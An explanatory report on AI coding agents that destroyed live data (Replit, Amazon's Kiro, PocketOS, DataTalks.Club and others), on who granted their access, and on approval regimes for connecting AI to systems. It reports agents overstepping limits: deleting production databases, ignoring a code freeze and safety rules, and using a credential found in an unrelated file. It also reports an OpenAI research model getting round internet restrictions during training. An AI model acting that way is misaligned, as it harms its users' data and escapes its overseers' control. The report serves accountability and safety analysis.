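In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* spread the story that an AI agent had wiped a finished season from a production server. The story came from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, which reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server. The broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*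 (Priestley, 2026). A backup had also failed. TV4's account is believable, partly because human error and a failed backup are also embarrassing.

A month earlier, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The deletion may well have happened, but the story relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, which is too little evidence to establish who gave the agent its access.

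### Access the owner gave knowingly

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes an incident from February 2026, when he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. He already managed the course platform there with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate, but he put both in one setup, which saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

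He also let the agent run Terraform's commands. The accident then took four steps:

1. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it manages. Grigorev had left his on an old computer, so Terraform found an empty list and began building duplicates of infrastructure that already existed.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
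3. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and put it in place of the current one, without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's list now included the whole live course platform.
4. The agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't stop it.

The command deleted the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it a day later.

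Grigorev had the authority to grant the access. He knew that the live platform was in the shared setup and chose to let the agent change that setup, so the grant was deliberate, though unwise. His mistake that night was about what one command would delete. The closest thing to a record of the grant is the conversation in which the agent advised against the arrangement.

According to Fortune (2026), the accident came from a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The missing file explains the duplicates, but the live platform was in danger because Grigorev had combined the two sites and delegated the delete command. He seems to agree, since he now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on AWS's deletion protection, which someone has to switch off before a database can be deleted.

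The July 2026 accident is similar, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from a Russian news report, Antipov's *"The database is destroyed. I am to blame"* (2026), that retells a developer's Reddit post. According to the report, the developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database and let it run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content.

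The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. The command can use a scratch database, which it wipes and rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent gave it the address of the live database instead. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 listings, and two tables were not rebuilt because the saved instructions predated them. Much of the data existed in backups and other sources, and the site was a personal project.

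An approval prompt might not have prevented this. A command called "diff" sounds as if it only compares things, so the developer would have had to notice the live database's address in one of its options and know what the program does with it. Giving the agent a copy of the database and no login to the live one would have prevented it even if nobody understood the command.

### Access that nobody had noticed

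Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-English instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

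Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but the warnings did not remove any of its access. SaaStr later explained that the agent could reach the live database directly while developing the app. The team had never considered that the preview and development versions might share a single database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, effectively confirmed this. He called the deletion unacceptable and said that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to the San Francisco news site SFist (2025). The agent's access to the live database had therefore come with the product. Replit had chosen how its service worked, but it couldn't have weighed what the agent might do to Lemkin's records in particular. Lemkin knew about the records but didn't know that development and live data shared a database.

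According to The Stack, Masad told users that Replit had backups and a one-click restore, so the data was less exposed than Lemkin's first posts suggested. Under Replit's current documentation, published apps have a separate live database, which opens as read-only in the database tool. Customers who want to be sure of the separation still have to follow the documentation's instructions for checking that their app has no other database connection.

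Amazon also had an accident, despite having far more experience of managing access. In December 2025, its coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated a system, causing a 13-hour outage, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. Engineers had let AI tools make changes without oversight. The tools had an operator's permissions, and no second person had to review what they did.

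Amazon publicly disputed this. It said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have run into the same problem. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had been using "a role with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.

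Amazon's defence of Kiro is reasonable as far as it goes, since someone with the same role could have broken the same system. But if the permissions were broader than expected, nobody had deliberately given them to the engineer, let alone to the agent. The agent inherited them by working under the engineer's role, even though Amazon sells access controls to other companies.

In its public reply, Amazon didn't say whether the engineer approved the deletion when Kiro asked or had let it work without asking. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It also says it examines such accidents in an internal process called Correction of Error. Staff may therefore know exactly how the role came to be so broad,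 but outsiders can't check.

### A key the agent found

PocketOS sells booking and payment software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was running the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The company's live database was hosted by Railway. Many retellings of the accident are unreliable, but both sides have published accounts that agree about the key.

On 24 April 2026, the agent was working in the company's staging environment, a separate area for testing, when it found a login that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway. The volume held the live database, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

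Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it could also do everything else in the Railway account. Crane says that nothing on the page where he created it warned him of this, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and concedes most of what Crane says. The token had the widest access Railway offers. Narrower kinds existed, but the page didn't make it obvious which to pick, and the easiest option gave the token more access than the work required.

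Nobody decided that a coding agent should be able to delete a live database. Crane made a token for his own use, Railway's page led him to one that was too powerful, somebody left it in a file, and Cursor let the agent read the file and send requests over the internet. Any of them could have prevented this. Railway's system accepted the deletion request because the token was valid, just as it would have accepted one from an ordinary script.

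The two accounts differ on how far a customer could have limited a token's access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway lists tokens that cover only one project, or one environment within it, so Crane is wrong about two of the three. He is right that tokens can't be limited by operation. In August 2026, a reply in the thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* on Railway's support forum confirmed that the company still had no read-only tokens.

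A token limited to staging would have saved the database. But if Crane needed to change web addresses for the live service, he needed a token for the live environment, and without limits on operations, the agent could presumably have used that token to delete the live disk as well. The forum reply also suggested telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. Crane says that PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project settings, and the agent deleted the disk anyway.

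A delay would have been more reliable. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours so customers could undo them, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer deleted the wrong live disk and asked for it back in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the same forum. Railway's staff replied that deletions requested by a program were immediate and permanent. No agent seems to have been involved, so Railway could have fixed this for its human users. After the PocketOS accident, it extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

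Crane's first post also overstates the eventual loss. He wrote, while Railway was still investigating, that the backups had been lost with the disk and that the latest usable copy was three months old. Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters, and by 27 April it had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. Even so, rental firms had customers arriving on a Saturday morning with no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

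Much of the coverage focused on the agent's written "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as testimony, but a model produced the text when asked to account for itself, and it may or may not describe why the agent acted. The request and the token's permissions are much better evidence of how the deletion was possible.

### The five accidents compared

None of the published accounts mentions anyone assessing, before the accident, what the agent would be able to do. Even Grigorev, who discussed the shared setup beforehand, considered it mainly as a way to save money.

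The incidents also differ in which limits would have helped. Delaying deletion protects a whole disk or database, whoever sends the request, but it doesn't help when an agent empties the tables without deleting the database. Giving the agent a separate test copy protects the tables, as long as the agent can't find a key to the live system.

| Accident | What the agent could reach | Who granted it | Chosen for this agent? | Record of the grant | Limit that would have prevented the loss |
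|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Replit, through the product's design | No, the user didn't know | None cited | Separate development and live databases |
| AWS, December 2025 | Live system behind a cost-tracking service | Whoever set up the engineer's role | No, the role was broader than expected | Possibly in Amazon's internal review | Narrower role, or review by a second person |
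| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | All infrastructure for the live platform | The owner | Yes | Conversation with the agent, as the owner recalls it | Separate setups, or deletion protection |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Everything in the Railway account | Nobody gave it to the agent; the founder made the token for another job | No | None cited beyond the founder's account of the token's purpose | Delayed deletion, or a token limited to staging |
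| Developer's website, July 2026 | Live database, with permission to change it | The developer | Yes | None cited beyond the developer's later post | Separate test copy |

### How typical are they?

Five detailed accounts of accidents can't show how common each pattern is. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) provides the largest available count. It comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. Cyera collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, used a Claude model to clean and group them, and had staff review the results. The staff verified 344 as relevant to businesses and concluded that in 188 of these an AI system had caused harm with no attacker involved. By the article's count, the largest group of severe cases was the 65 in which agents had deleted data or code.

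Cyera's total of 188 is only approximate. Its three main categories add up to 218, and the article doesn't explain the difference. The text gives 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm, while the chart gives 69 and 10. Some of the examples also have little to do with agents' permissions. At Sears, for instance, 3.7 million customer records from an AI support service were in a database that anyone on the internet could open.

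One user told Claude Code to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency meant to hold the value of a dollar, into a different trading account. The user had presumably given the agent access so that it could trade, but the same access let it move almost the whole balance.

Cyera can tell little about how agents got their access, because its sources seldom record it. It draws partly on incident trackers such as the OECD's. The OECD's entry on Grigorev's accident is *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). Its AI-generated summary reports that he lost the data, although AWS had restored the database a week before the entry's date. The summary attributes the accident to "overreliance and insufficient safeguards", which would fit almost any of these cases, regardless of what the owner knew about the agent's access.

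Cyera also misses accidents that nobody reports. A company that restores a backup in ten minutes has little reason to publicise the accident, and one that never notices a corrupted record can't report it. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their collection favours dramatic public incidents. The television story suggests that a tracker can also overcount, since one that relied on the first headlines would have included an agent accident that didn't happen.

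The count also isn't adjusted for the number of people using agents. Cyera found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump starting in December, which it attributes to people giving agents more freedom rather than to new models. That may be part of it, but many more people were also using agents. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and twice as many users would probably have about twice as many accidents even if nobody changed a permission.

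Cyera's advice also looks weaker against the five accidents. One of its main recommendations, to give an agent no more authority than the person it represents, would have prevented none of them as far as the accounts show, because each agent was using access its user already had. Its first recommendation, to require approval for irreversible actions, would probably have prevented the PocketOS accident. It would have helped Grigorev less, since he saw the destroy command coming and let it run. People also often approve prompts without weighing them.

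Anthropic's February 2026 study has a large sample of ordinary activity, which Cyera lacks. It covers 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's API, and Claude classified each call. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

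If these figures are roughly right, most agent actions are supervised and low-risk, and accidents are rare. But the 0.8% of sampled actions classed as irreversible still amounts to about 8,000. Anthropic doesn't report how many of those had no human involvement. If people were involved in them as often as in other actions, about 2,200 happened without anyone involved, but the true number could be close to zero or several times higher. There is some reason to worry more about complex tasks, since people appeared to be involved in 67% of calls for those, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks.

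The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it classified a case as involving nobody, but it sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads text written by people, even though nobody is supervising it. On the other hand, a customer's staff or software may review the agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see.

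Anthropic also saw each call in isolation, so it couldn't follow an agent from one action to the next. It couldn't reliably tell a live system from a test either, and it suspects that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security exercises. Each call counts separately, so an agent that makes a thousand small edits counts a thousand times as much as one that sends a single payment. Almost half the sample was software work, and none of it came from agents built on other companies' models.

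The main gap on the question of access is that a tool call doesn't show what else its credential allows. An agent told to work only in staging may hold a key that can delete everything, and a model reading the conversation could classify it as having restricted permissions. The PocketOS agent had safety rules, a task in a test environment and a person who could step in. If it mistook the live disk for a test disk, as it later wrote, a classifier reading the same conversation could have made the same mistake and recorded the deletion as a routine action by an agent with safeguards.

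## Where is connecting an AI system a formal, signed-off step?

In the US, a company usually needs the regulator's permission before it can sell AI software that diagnoses disease. Three senior defence officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive them. OpenAI now reviews its most capable models before they leave the isolated systems where it trains them. But these checks apply to particular products, uses or companies, and people can connect a general-purpose model to a door lock or a robot arm without triggering any of them.

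### How engineers approve a controller

Safety engineers begin with what a controller can move and whom that could hurt. Suppose a factory wants a computer to control the valve that heats a tank of solvent. The engineers would typically work through five steps:

1. In a hazard analysis, they list the ways the controller could cause harm. It might leave the valve open, for example, until the tank bursts.
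2. They state an operating range, such as one solvent, in one tank, between 10°C and 80°C.
3. They add protection that doesn't depend on the controller, such as a separate switch that closes the valve at 90°C. Engineers call this functional safety, meaning safety that depends on equipment responding correctly.
4. They write a safety case, which sets out why the tank is safe enough and gives the evidence.
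5. A named person with the authority to refuse signs it. If someone later changes the solvent or raises the limit, the engineers have to look at the case again.

A grant made this way would normally be deliberate, because the signatory knows what the controller can do, and auditable, because the next manager can find out who signed, when, and based on what assessment.

The second step is the hardest to apply to general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) both define a safety case as an argument about a system in a given context. The tank has such a context, but a language model may be summarising a contract in one window and running a pump in another.

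Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that traditional assurance methods require developers to have a "near-complete understanding" of how a system works and what its hazards are. Nobody has this for a large neural network, because people can't analyse its workings in enough detail and tests cover only a small part of the situations it may meet. A developer who doesn't know where customers will use the model also can't list its hazards.

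Their answer is to leave the AI unassured and put a simple guard around it.

### Protecting an aircraft from its own autopilot

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy gives an example from aviation in a January 2025 white paper on guardrails. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Engineers can protect the stall margin, the distance an aircraft keeps from that point, by limiting the commands that reach the hinged control surfaces that steer it, whatever the AI proposes.

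Suppose a wing stalls at 15 degrees and the engineers set a limit of 12. The aircraft is flying at 11 degrees when the AI commands a sharp climb. The limiter, which is ordinary software, reads the angle from its sensors and calculates that the command would take the wing to 16 degrees. It reduces the command so that the wing stops at 12, then sends the reduced command to the tail.

The engineers only have to show that the limiter works at every speed and weight the aircraft is allowed to fly at, which is a much smaller job than understanding the AI. They don't need to know why the AI tried to climb. It may have misread the weather, or an attacker may have tricked it. Similarly, Stripe's approval rule holds back a refund above £50, whatever led the model to request it.

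A guard this simple can also do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking, which US rules will require on new cars by September 2029. Engineers can give strong assurance for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the brakes may slam on for an empty cardboard box and cause a rear-end crash. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer that would treat the box as a possible danger early and change lanes. That layer uses machine learning and nobody can fully assure it, but it is only meant to make emergency stops rarer.

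Boeing's 737 MAX had protective software that pushed the nose down when a sensor reported too steep an angle. False readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The aircraft had been through safety assessments and government certification. But during development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail, so the paperwork described a weaker system than the one that flew. Key certification staff at the regulator later told the US transport department's inspector general that they hadn't known about the change. Similarly, after the online shop changed its refund limit in August, anything the manager had agreed to in May no longer matched the system in use.

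### Who has to approve what today

**Industrial plants.** In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies advise the operators of power stations, waterworks and similar sites. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. They want operators to:

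- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop
- approve new connection paths, such as remote access, as they would for any other new system
- test on separate equipment before going live
- send data out of the plant for the AI to read, so that it needs no standing access inside
- keep a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

They also tell operators to ask suppliers what AI their products contain, and to insist on being able to turn it off. Few companies seem to have made the same demands of software suppliers that add agents to their products.

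The agencies only "encourage" operators to follow this advice, so connecting a model to a pump without approval breaks no rule in the document, though it may break one that governs the operator's industry. The agencies also acknowledge that current AI standards suit office systems better than industrial ones. They say plants typically use language models in the business network, on data exported from the machinery, and use narrower models for prediction and fault detection on the plant floor.

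The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts many low-risk medical devices from review. For most others, the maker must submit evidence for a stated use, and an official signs the decision letter. A later change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application.

Because AI software changes often, the FDA lets makers submit a plan with their application that sets out which changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what results they will accept. They can then make those changes without applying again. Coding agents have no equivalent process. When Anthropic changed what Claude Code could do without asking permission, customers learned about it from a notice or a release note, and no outside body had approved limits on such changes in advance.

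However, the FDA's authority depends on what the software is for. A program that finds tumours in scans is a medical device, but one that only schedules appointments or handles bills isn't. A hospital could therefore connect an agent to its booking system without the FDA's permission, even though a wrongly cancelled operation can harm a patient.

**Autonomous weapons.** US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as issued in January 2023, has the clearest list of signatories. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also give the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also give the second. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human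 judgment over the use of force". The military must retest any weapon it changes after operational testing.

The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. It also exempts several types of weapon from the senior review, including some that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The department set these rules itself and can change them.

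The most important exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. If a model recommends the targets and an officer accepts them, the weapon may need no senior review. The exemption relies on the officer to weigh each recommendation, but people who approve many similar requests often stop considering each one.

**The EU AI Act** applies to many more kinds of work. It classes AI as high-risk if, for example, it screens job applicants, assesses whether someone can get credit or serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. The supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee and stop it, and must sign a declaration that the system meets the rules, giving the signatory's name and position. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do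 it, and must keep logs.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers then moved to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. On that timetable, deployers do not have to name an overseer yet.

Even then, the shop's refund agent would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk list. For systems on the list, the deployer's main duty is to choose who oversees the AI. A company could appoint a well-trained overseer and still let a developer give the system an old key that grants far too much access.

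### OpenAI's reviews of its own models

No regulator licenses the training of AI models in the US, so a laboratory that wants a formal approval step has to create one. OpenAI has started to. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company divides a model's life into three stages and reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next. The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the stages:

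| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, company Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI treats moving a model from research to staff use as a major change in risk, because the model can then affect the company's own systems. Before allowing it, staff test how the model behaves, partly by replaying records of past coding work, and how easy it is to monitor. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. Still,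 people with authority consider a large increase in access before it happens, so this is much closer to a deliberate grant than anything that happened to the developer's key at the shop.

The arrangement was tested on 20 September this year, when a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did.

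Writing down those two assumptions meant that when the first one failed, everyone could see that the approval no longer held, and the company acted on that at considerable cost. Replit and Lemkin had also falsely assumed that an agent working on an app couldn't damage live data, but nobody had written that assumption down for anyone to check.

The second assumption held up better, though the response was slow. Monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the run. A month earlier, OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most serious alerts was false. If this was such an alert, they exceeded the limit by around two hours.

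OpenAI now has a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the system fails, output from frontier research runs stops too. This is good engineering, but most of the two and a half hours probably went on deciding to stop, which a faster switch doesn't shorten. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists further ways out among their findings, so the claim that a model can't reach the internet needs regular testing.

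OpenAI doesn't claim that its documents match those in aviation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a type of training in which a model improves by trial and feedback.

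The biggest difference from aviation is that OpenAI writes, reviews and approves the case itself. Outsiders test its most capable models before release but can't withhold permission. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* links the company's practices to California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them wait for approval.

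However, the company has accepted delays and higher computing costs for these checks, which suggests that they are more than a formality. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Bengio and colleagues worry that a competitor could avoid that cost.

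The reviews also end at release. OpenAI's staff can test how a model treats credentials in general, but they can't know that the shop's developer will run it with access to a live Stripe key. A model can pass both reviews and then get its most dangerous access from a customer in a few minutes.

### When a general-purpose model gets a body

For decades, engineers could make an industrial robot safe by mapping its movements and putting a cage or a laser tripwire around them. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, argues that this no longer works when a general-purpose model decides what a robot does from one moment to the next. Such models already run on hardware in logistics, laboratories and weapons, according to Alt, in *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*. Who has to approve the connection depends mostly on where the machine is:

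| Machine | Who must sign off before a model controls it |
|---|---|
| Humanoid on an EU production line | Whoever supplies or assembles the machine signs a declaration that it meets safety rules; the employer must also assess the risk to staff |
| Simulated humanoid | Nobody |
| Equipment in a US chemistry laboratory | The employer or a delegate, if the laboratory's own safety plan requires prior approval for that procedure |
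| Lock or heater at home | Nobody besides the owner |
| Hobby robot | In practice, nobody besides the builder |

In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, but formal checks are likely because Mercedes-Benz has long experience with dangerous machinery. The success rate measures how useful the robot is, not how safe it is. If it handled 1,000 parts in a shift, it would fail about 40 times, and a safety engineer would want to know whether those failures were dropped parts or movements that could injure someone.

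She would also have to rethink the emergency stop. Cutting the power makes a bolted-down arm safe, but it could make a humanoid fall on the person who pressed the button.

EU law doesn't fully deal with the change of controller. Most machinery makers may assess their own products. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover AI in machinery only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and only if the law also requires an outside assessment. The rules may therefore not cover a model that chooses which part to pick up, provided that something else is responsible for preventing the machine from hitting people. That division is sensible if the other safeguard works. From 20 January 2027, new EU machinery rules will require outside assessment of safety components that keep changing through machine learning.

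In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had ordinary language models control a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Nobody needs permission for this, and nobody should, because a simulated robot can't cause physical harm. But a developer may be able to point much the same program at a real robot by changing where it sends its commands, just as the shop turned simulated refunds into real ones by changing a key. In a factory, someone should assess the risk before that change, but no one is required to do so in a garage.

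One of the riskier groups of tool calls in Anthropic's February study of its API consisted of requests to move containers of reactive chemicals around a laboratory. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a robot moved any containers, and some of the calls may have come from tests. If they were real, US workplace rules would be relevant. These require a laboratory that uses hazardous chemicals to have a written safety plan, put a named officer in charge of it and state which procedures need approval in advance. But the laboratory decides which procedures those are, so a plan from 2019 might require approval for a new reaction without mentioning the use of an AI system to choose which container to fetch.

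At home, connecting a model involves almost no formal step. Someone who connects one to her home automation system may give it access to the lights, the heating and the front door by ticking boxes on the same screen. The lock's maker had to meet product rules to sell the lock, but probably assumed that a person with a phone would open it. Someone who builds a hobby robot also designs it, installs it and is responsible for its safety, and is usually the person nearest to it.

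### Why some checks last

Companies now do risk assessments mainly because workplace safety laws require them, not only because the danger is visible. The same robot arm can break the same bones in a factory and in a garage, but only the factory has to do a risk assessment, because the laws apply to workplaces. The danger probably explains why people demanded those laws.

Slow hardware installation used to help oversight because the controller and the machine arrived together, and an inspector could examine both during the months it took to install them. A general-purpose model can take over a robot installed and approved years earlier, and the switch may take an afternoon. Lee is right that a factory takes a long time to build, but this is less reassuring when a model can be connected to an existing factory.

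Liability gives a company a reason to check even without an inspection. Barez points out that courts haven't settled who pays when an AI-driven robot injures someone. It could be the person who gave the command, the firm that built the robot's body or the one that trained the model, and each has less reason to be careful if it expects another to pay. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, making it easier for an injured person to claim against its maker. Liability is a weaker incentive where the owner has little money to lose, or where the harm is too small or too scattered for anyone to sue.

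Licensing works best, because the work can't lawfully begin without somebody's agreement. But it requires a specific thing to license, such as an aircraft type or a scanner for a particular disease. A regulator asked to approve a model for every machine anyone might attach it to would face Bloomfield and Rushby's problem of unknown hazards, and would have to either refuse or approve almost everything.

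The machine's limits are easier to approve. Barez wants zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter, and a physical brake that works when the AI fails. An engineer can test both without knowing which model the owner will connect later, so the approval can remain valid if the model changes.

That only works for harms that an engineer can measure. Barez gives the example of a robot pouring from a kettle. The tilt and the flow are the same whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so no limit on the arm's speed or force could prevent the second without also preventing the first. A zone around the child would help if the sensors could find her hand every time. If they can't, somebody has to decide whether the robot should handle boiling water in that kitchen, and at present whoever bought the robot makes that decision.

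## Can anyone establish afterwards who allowed what?

When an agent makes a mistake, its owner can usually find out what it did, but it is harder to find out who allowed it, because software records actions automatically and few people write down the decisions behind them. WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026) gives a rough idea of the difference. The Harris Poll questioned 300 executives and vice presidents in spring 2026. Among organisations using or piloting agents, 49% monitored them continuously, but only 18% said security staff had formally listed and approved every agent.

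WitnessAI sells AI security software. "Every agent" is also a strict test, since a company with 40 agents would fail by missing one. But even the 18% may lack the records an auditor needs, because a security team can approve an agent without writing down what access it approved, or why.

### Two kinds of record

An action log records what an agent did. An entry in the shop's log might read: "6 October, 14:12. Refund of £45 on order 8841. Support agent's live key. Succeeded."

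A grant record shows who gave an agent access, what access they gave, when, and on the basis of what assessment. For the same refund, it might read: "On 12 August, the administrator let refunds of up to £50 go through without review. She knew the support agent held a live key that could issue them. She had checked 200 recent refunds and found three mistakes. The permission expires on 12 November."

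Action logs are common because programs write them automatically and people need them every week. Developers use them to fix bugs, and bookkeepers use them to match payments to orders. Nobody needs a record of why access was granted on the day it is granted, because everyone involved still remembers the reason. Somebody has to write that record by hand for a later reader, who may never need it, because software can log that a setting changed from one value to another but not what the person who changed it knew.

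The advice companies get also tends to leave out the decision to grant access. Okta sells identity software, and its *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) tells organisations to establish where their agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. A company could answer all three questions and still not know who decided to give the agents that access.

### Tracing one wrong refund

Suppose the £45 refund was a mistake. The customer had only asked where her parcel was, and it arrived the next day. In December, the shop's accountant tries to trace the refund to a decision.

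| What she needs | Where she would look | Do ordinary systems keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | Support inbox | Yes, usually in full |
| The tool call | Agent software's log | Only if the developer chose to save it |
| The account used | Payment provider's log | Yes, although several programs may share one key |
| Date and author of the key's permissions | Payment provider's account history | Partly: often a date and a login, but no reason |
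| The approval setting on 6 October | Settings page, or its history | Often only today's setting |
| Any assessment behind the access | Emails, tickets, people's memories | No, unless the company requires one |

If the developer saved the tool calls, the accountant might find the request, the call and the key within an hour. These records would show that the model misread a question about a late parcel and that the agent software sent the refund to the payment provider. This is enough to correct the agent's instructions, and many companies would investigate no further.

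It takes longer to establish who allowed the key's permissions. The account history shows that they were set in May under the developer's login, but the operations manager had asked him to copy them for the launch. She asked him in a meeting, so the only written evidence has his name on it rather than hers.

The approval rule now covers refunds above £50. Without a history of the setting, the accountant can't tell whether the same limit applied in October. If she does find a history, with the administrator's name and a date in August, she still has to find out whether the administrator knew that an agent held a live key, because otherwise the grant wasn't deliberate. The administrator's answer in December is poor evidence, because by then she has heard about the refund and would have to admit to either bad judgment or not knowing what the setting did.

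Nobody assessed the agent's access, but the accountant can't establish that from the missing record alone, because it would also be missing if somebody had made an assessment and lost it.

### Where the chain breaks

The shop is an easy case because it has only a handful of staff and its agent has its own key. In larger companies, the log may not identify the agent. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% of organisations couldn't reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. The note's figures are only approximate, because it pools surveys that security vendors paid for and the Alliance describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed.

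According to the note, 31% of organisations let agents work under a person's identity. If the shop's agent had used a support worker's login, the log would show her issuing the refund at 14:12, even if she was at lunch. This is worse than a gap in the log, because the accountant would see her name and have no reason to keep looking.

Another 43% rely on shared service accounts. If an agent, a nightly script and two developers all use the same account, the log shows only that one of the four issued the refund.

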